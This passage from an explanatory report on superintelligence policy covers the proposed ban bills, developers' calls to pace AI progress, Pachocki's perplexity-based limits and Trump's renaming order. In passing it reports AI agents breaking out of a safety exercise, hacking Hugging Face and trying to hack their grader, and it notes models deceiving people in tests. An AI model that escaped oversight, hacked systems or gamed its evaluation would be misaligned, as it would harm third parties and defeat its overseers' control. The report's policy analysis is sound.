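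Russell's reading would treat AI like medicines, whose makers must prove them safe before selling them. But a drug company may develop and test a drug before proving it safe, whereas the Statement would prohibit development itself. Scientists would have to agree that a superintelligence was controllable without having seen one, using only theory and experiments with weaker systems. Dwarkesh Patel argued to Ilya Sutskever that people make technologies safe mostly by using them and fixing what goes wrong. If he is right, scientists might never reach that agreement. Supporters can reply that this is why nobody should build a superintelligence, because a mistake with one might leave no one able to fix it. Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that the conditional prohibition would be closer to permanent than its wording implies.

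Some critics worry more about whoever enforces the rules. An authority able to find and close AI projects anywhere in the world would be very powerful, and even more so if it could later license one project to go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly because it would leave advanced AI in fewer hands. FLI answers that the race is more dangerous. Its website summarises Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* as arguing that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". FLI also stresses that companies could still build controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education.

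If Aguirre is right, no company or government would gain lasting power by winning the race to superintelligence, which removes one motive for racing. But this does not address the power a ban would give its enforcer. The draft agreement partly limits that power, because inspectors would monitor large data centres but not personal computers. Its restrictions on research are more worrying, since they would give governments a reason to monitor what scientists write and say to each other.

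The remaining objection is that rivals would cheat, so a ban would only hold back the countries that obeyed it. Supporters have a reasonable answer for now, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and both are hard to hide. That answer gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, so delay makes any agreement harder to enforce.

### From a petition to a bill

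A bill that mentioned superintelligence was already before the US Senate when FLI published the Statement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and give Congress evidence for regulating it, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The programme would have to watch for systems that match or exceed human cognition in most domains and might modify themselves to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would require options for preventing or managing superintelligence but would not prohibit it. It went to committee on 29 September, and the Senate has not debated it.

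FLI widened its campaign in 2026. In February it began a multimillion-dollar effort to win federal and state AI safety rules, and in March it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration covers far more than superintelligence. Its theme is a choice between AI that replaces people, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and AI that extends what people can do.

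The first bill in Congress for an outright ban came from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a safety exercise that summer and hacked another company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or halt development if they could not make their systems safe.

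The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no conditions for lifting the ban, so it is stricter than the Statement. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The pause would cover AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

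The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is much nearer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already do it. Stan describes the bill's text as requiring a system to beat humans in most domains, which is a higher bar but still well below the Statement's. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the signatories fear, but nobody can safely confirm by experiment that a system has this ability.

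Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a sensible attempt to act before superintelligence exists. But researchers have already found current models deceiving people in tests, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted "deceive".

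Some people in the technology industry told Casar that America should not pause alone. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own appetite for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry about China. The bill does more to address it by making international agreements and export controls official policy. But President Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares Sanders's concern about superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

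Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading developers backed the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It is now H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. In November, the campaign group Food & Water Watch was still using a petition, *Congress*, to ask members to sponsor it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again.

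## July to December 2026: Developers ask for limits on their own systems

In July, two months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to help make it possible to slow AI development. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed limits on how fast or how far AI should advance, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure the limits.

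### The employees' statement

The statement is less than a page long. Its signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn of a "real risk" that AI will then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

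They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Superintelligence Statement had demanded much more nine months earlier, and the senior leaders of the major developers had not signed it. The smaller request helps to explain why senior leaders signed this time. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and is now at Anthropic, also signed. Constantin gives the number of signatories in July as 1,134, and the list has since grown to 1,171.

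The statement does not use the word "superintelligence". Its argument is based on automated AI research, so people could sign without agreeing on what superintelligence is or whether anyone can build it. Some of the comments below the statement make stronger claims. Zhao wrote that developers would soon have AI able to outperform the best humans "on almost every metric of intelligence", which is close to Bostrom's definition, except that Bostrom required a machine to greatly exceed people. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. All the commenters wrote in a personal capacity, so Zhao was not speaking for Meta.

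John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

In an essay on 6 September, Pachocki went further than the statement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He thought no developer understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The article described this as an odd position for the head of research at the company releasing products fastest.

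### Amodei's case for slowing down

Six days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Anthropic had always argued that a careful company should stay at the front of the field and set an example. Amodei still believed this, but two things had convinced him that it was no longer enough.

One was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

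The other was the summer's break-out at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which he thought could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not see the episode as OpenAI's failure alone, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

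Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
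3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides are complying.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and asked governments to require it of everyone else. The other steps depend on the first, because an agreed limit on the pace of development is useless if nobody can see how fast a company is developing its systems.

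Amodei used "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have. It does not require developers to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In his view, today's models misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers could now use a pause to study them.

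This is a good answer for alignment research but a weaker one for governance. In July, Amodei signed the employees' statement that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. Governments and companies could have begun work on inspections, reporting rules and international agreements in 2023, when the models were still harmless.

### Who should do the regulating

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) criticised it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing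 he wants the government to require of its competitors.

Karpf's most specific objection concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited a precedent in banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept these supervisors and backs them with large fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic funds similar salaries for the evaluators, they depend on the company they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much for the same work, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

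Karpf overstates his main charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators and says that coordination will need government support. Karpf's point about pay and independence is much stronger, and a law would not fully solve the problem, since government inspectors can also leave for better-paid jobs. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example, is too small to be a meaningful check and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

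An evaluator without powers can still tell the public what it finds. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei relies on it in his essay. But a company that disliked such a report could refuse access next time.

Karpf doubts that AI companies should set their own limits. American antitrust law may also prevent them from setting limits together, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell. A joint promise to delay better models closely resembles such an agreement, even if the motive is safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

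On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

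The subscribers' difficulty is that several executives can publicly say that slower progress would be better without having agreed on anything, and all four companies were still competing hard. Companies could only adopt a shared numerical limit by agreeing to it, so the legal risk grows as the proposals become more specific. A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

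### Pachocki proposes a number

Amodei's essay left open how to measure the pace of AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In post-training, they teach this base model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Pachocki argues that progress in AI is mostly progress in prediction, and that most modern techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. He describes pretraining as training a "compressor", because a program that can predict text can also store it in less space by giving likely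 tokens short codes.

To score a base model, a developer takes some text that the model has never seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i based on the tokens before it, and Σ means adding up over the whole text. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0.

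Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30. Dividing by three and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of about 0.77. Raising e (about 2.718) to minus this score converts it back into a probability of 46%. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, and it is slightly lower than their ordinary average of 52% because low probabilities reduce it more.

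Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code. The table below takes its figures and descriptions from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German article about the proposal. The third column converts each score into the geometric mean probability of the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as machine-learning researchers usually do.

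| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
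| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Between GPT-4 and the newer model, the probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. (With base-2 logarithms, the same scores would mean 53% and 59%.) Small gains per token multiply over a longer text. The score fell by 0.15 per token, or 15 over a hundred tokens, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. The newer model therefore assigns a typical hundred-token piece of OpenAI's code about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 did. To improve that much, a model presumably has to get better at predicting the hard tokens, which depend on understanding what the program is for.

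Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go below the first limit until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do. Developers could then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

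He prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because models soon get nearly everything right on those, so researchers have to keep inventing harder ones. Perplexity has stayed the same kind of measurement for years, and he thinks it has been a reliable predictor of new abilities.

He sees the matter as urgent because of what happened in mathematics. When OpenAI moved to the model that scores about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's Slack. He thinks advances in pretraining itself could arrive in a similar "avalanche" as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve as quickly.

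Judging by the scores, there may not be much time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out the company's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, so it could easily change.

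### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the measure. Each developer tests its models on its own text, so OpenAI's scores cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's or Google's. People also cannot tell from a score what a model can do. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that nobody is testing for some of them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which past scores. Developers would therefore have to choose a safety limit without knowing what it would prevent.

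Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would not reach 0. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove nearly two-thirds of the avoidable error, but only about 15% if it were 0.30. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow much bigger jumps in ability near the end of the series than at the beginning.

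The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the base model. Teaching a model to reason before it answers greatly improves what it can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that time came from post-training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built most of what OpenAI released before the end of 2025.

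In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He compared their base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predicted recent text, with the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. That is 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the best private models follow the same pattern, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

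Halving the speed might be very valuable, and Ivanov thinks it could even be the right amount of slowdown. But companies that could not improve their base models would move people and computers to post-training, so the real slowdown could be smaller than these figures.

Ivanov also mentions that developers might cheat. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has an infinitely bad perplexity on any text containing one, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. That trick would fool nobody, but subtler ones may exist. Companies are usually tempted to make their models look better than they are, but under a limit on perplexity they would want their base models to look worse, which evaluators have much less practice in catching.

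Other criticisms seem easier to answer. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so two equally good models can get different scores. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters or bytes instead of tokens, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. A fair comparison would also need text that no developer had trained on, which suggests an outside body should keep the text and run the test.

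The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. One possible reason is that OpenAI tests on code and has trained its recent models more heavily on it. Ivanov got similar results with web pages and code, which counts against this explanation, though he did not test OpenAI's models. OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

O'Shei's other objection is that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do" once it has access to a computer system. He would rather base limits on tests of how models behave in isolated environments. Such tests are necessary, and Pachocki does not propose to drop them. But the Hugging Face agents escaped during a safety exercise, so running dangerous models in isolation is also risky, whereas a developer can calculate perplexity without letting the model act.

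The limits on training compute in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement and Sanders's bill get weaker as training methods improve. A limit on perplexity also avoids this problem, because it applies to a better base model however the developer made it. But inspectors can count chips before training begins, while they can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test. They would also need access to the model, which companies guard more closely than records of their electricity use.

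The proposal will not work unless other companies publish comparable figures. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its scores because competitors could use them to judge its progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural thing to track and hoped that others would follow. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named one.

### Two proposals on one day

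On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published further proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the September plan into an outline for American legislation. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) linked the timing to the Democrats' coming control of Congress. AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans.

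Amodei wants a law to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and a way of pacing the most advanced AI in general. The first three would let outsiders see what developers are doing, and the last two would slow developers down. Those last two match the two reasons he gave in September. At that time he was asking companies to coordinate, but he now wants Congress to write the rules. Anthropic had by this time begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord signed by AI executives recommended similar steps.

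According to Stanton, the essay also warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, which was Karpf's complaint. Two of Amodei's positions are consistent with that warning, since a company writing rules for its own convenience would be unlikely to propose them. He thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter rules, and that a company which obeys the law should still have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Other requests suit Anthropic better. For example, he supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

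Amodei still opposes a complete halt. He considers it infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead and AI will bring great benefits. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His claim of infeasibility has the same problem as OpenAI's in 2023, since enforcing a speed limit takes most of the powers needed to enforce a halt. His case against a halt therefore depends on whether the benefits and the lead over authoritarian states are worth the remaining risk.

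In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and he agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. But he describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race on safety, which he says encourages competitors to compete in both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate".

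*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post by Altman and Greg Brockman, is the only one of these documents to focus on limiting superintelligence. They write that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, but that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its own future. They think every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

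Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They recommend measuring progress with Pachocki's perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

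They argue that everyone has to follow the same rules, because otherwise careful companies fall behind. Their example is OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop by itself for eleven days, far short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

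Perplexity does not fit the first principle very well, because the principle compares AI with people and perplexity only compares models with each other. Someone who writes excellent software may be very bad at guessing the exact next token in someone else's code, so a human's perplexity score would be a poor measure of ability. OpenAI would need another way to measure how much smarter than people its models had become. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how much smarter the models should be.

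In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a developer that accepted the second principle would have to stop at a threshold if it could not show that its safeguards worked, and the limit could stay in place for years. But as Constantin pointed out, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. Until somebody fills these gaps, each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. In May 2023, when superintelligence seemed further off, Altman and Brockman had been more specific about enforcement and wanted an international authority to handle it.

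## September to December 2026: Governments adopt the word

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They were using the word in a narrower sense than the order, which applied it to AI in general. In November, Britain's prime minister and a Chinese Communist Party journal also warned about loss of control, but used other terms.

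### The renaming order

Trump had proposed the new name about a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order cites no other consultation. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

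The order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), applies to agencies' letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, or statutes, which only Congress can amend. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal language may diverge from the terms that state laws, international standards and companies' compliance rules use for the same systems.

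The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. It sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk, and a program that recommends films.

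The borrowed definition might exclude some of the machines that people usually mean by superintelligence. It requires "human-defined objectives", and a machine that had begun to choose its own goals would arguably not qualify. A lawyer could reply that its developers must have given it an initial objective. But Congress wrote the definition with tools in mind, and the order did not update it.

The order's stated reason is that the old name no longer fits AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its claim that the best current systems do far more than copy or automate separate human abilities. According to Stanciuc, the White House's fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This is a strange reading of "artificial", which normally means that people made something. And if the old name undersells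 the best systems, that is a reason to rename only those systems, and not simpler government software such as spam filters.

The order also praises AI for amplifying human ingenuity and helping Americans do what was previously impossible. This description of a very good tool is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view than to anything I. J. Good or Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence.

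### How people used the new name

Most federal officials complied, but inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department, on its web page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the twelve projects it listed for one of its offices had "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, said it was updating its communications.

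On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Under the order's definition, the name means only that the force deals with AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority, so any power it has comes from the president and its members' own jobs.

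Some Democrats refused to use the new name. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not say "SI" either, except about a frontier language model "close to" or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu objected only to how the federal order used the term, and his exception is closer to its usual meaning.

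Trump has used the word in both senses. He has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, which treats the change as a matter of branding. But on 4 December, after praising the new name, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. That worry would not apply to a simple system such as a spam filter, so he seems to have meant very capable systems.

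TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had started using the name. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was already selling "personal superintelligence", and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned that people could hardly control a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. The word is therefore also ambiguous at Meta, where it can now refer to AI in general, a personal assistant or a threat to human control.

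### The missing definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. According to *AI by any other name?* by Dickey, an attorney, Kratsios was to draft language for Congress, suggest changes to the laws that already mention AI, and recommend any further executive action.

The federal government had adopted the word but seems not to have published a definition by then. On 6 December, more than a week after the deadline, Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the government's meaning of the term. Kratsios may have sent the president a draft in private.

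Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it, he stressed the benefits of Super Intelligence for science and the economy, described American work on model testing and cybersecurity, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. None of these points indicates how capable a system would have to be to count as Super Intelligence.

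Kratsios could keep the broad definition, but Congress would then only be changing the name used in laws such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, not what those laws cover. Or he could propose a narrow definition that covers only the most capable systems. Agencies would then need another name for everything else, and the order directs them not to use the obvious one, "artificial intelligence".

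A narrow definition, with an official test that separated superintelligence from ordinary AI, would be more useful to anyone who wanted to regulate it, including people who opposed a ban. It would also help the administration's opponents, which may be one reason for the administration not to hurry to write one. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence six days before Trump signed the order, and the bill's weakest point was its definition of the term. The broad definition makes such a ban harder to propose, because in federal language a ban on Super Intelligence would be a ban on all AI.

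### The executives' accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump met the heads of several technology companies at the White House and announced an agreement called the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities. Six executives signed it:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Elon Musk of SpaceXAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta

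Trump also signed the accord. Stanciuc lists the signatories but took the signed pages for part of the executive order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the accord is a separate document. This is more plausible, since an executive order needs only the president's signature.

The accord has two main commitments. Each company will keep strong internal controls to make sure its technology behaves as intended, and will fix problems promptly. Each will also work with external auditors, who will check that its controls and monitoring are effective and that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump said a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it.

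The second commitment related to recent events: when Brockman signed, OpenAI was nine days into its pause in training, and the Hugging Face break-out had happened that summer. The accord responds to problems that had already occurred in existing systems, and none of its main commitments limits how capable future systems may be. The developers themselves proposed such limits two months later.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. TechSpot found no mention of a penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the auditors' findings. Earlier that month, Amodei had asked governments to go much further by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

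The accord still has some value because six executives have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safety controls, and a company that later refused would have to explain why. But Dave Karpf's objection to Amodei's evaluators applies even more strongly here, since an auditor has a strong incentive to soften its criticism when the company picks the auditor and can keep the report private. Zuckerberg said the purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, but audits they can't read will do little to reassure them.

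The voluntary approach was deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach reaches only the companies that choose to sign, and Safe Superintelligence and Microsoft did not.

### A narrower meaning from a friendly think tank

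On 2 November, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". The foundation gave the term a different meaning from the order's, although the change looks like compliance. Hammond, who directs the programme, writes in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that artificial intelligence is an umbrella term for everything from language models and chess engines to spam filters. He reserves Super Intelligence for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions", and adds that these agents may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain.

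The words "persistent" and "goal-directed" in this definition exclude programs that answer one question and stop, however good the answer is. "Along multiple dimensions" excludes a chess engine, which beats every human but only at chess. The definition is still much less demanding than Bostrom's, since an agent that beat the experts at programming and mathematics but was hopeless at everything else would seem to qualify.

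Hammond says that today's frontier models already qualify as Super Intelligence "by any commonsense definition". His evidence is that they can work on a problem in large teams for weeks, operate arbitrary software, find security flaws that people had missed for decades, and contribute significantly to research. He also writes of "true Super Intelligence" in connection with AI that automates its own research, which suggests that he uses the term both for current systems and for a further stage they have not reached.

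Hammond has a reasonable answer to the objection that today's best systems are built in much the same way as older ones, as deep neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. He grants the point but borrows an argument from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" pointed out that large collections of particles behave in ways nobody could predict by studying a few of them. Chemistry needs its own laws even though everything in it obeys physics. Hammond thinks policy works the same way, so it would be a mistake to treat Super Intelligence as an extension of old debates about social media algorithms.

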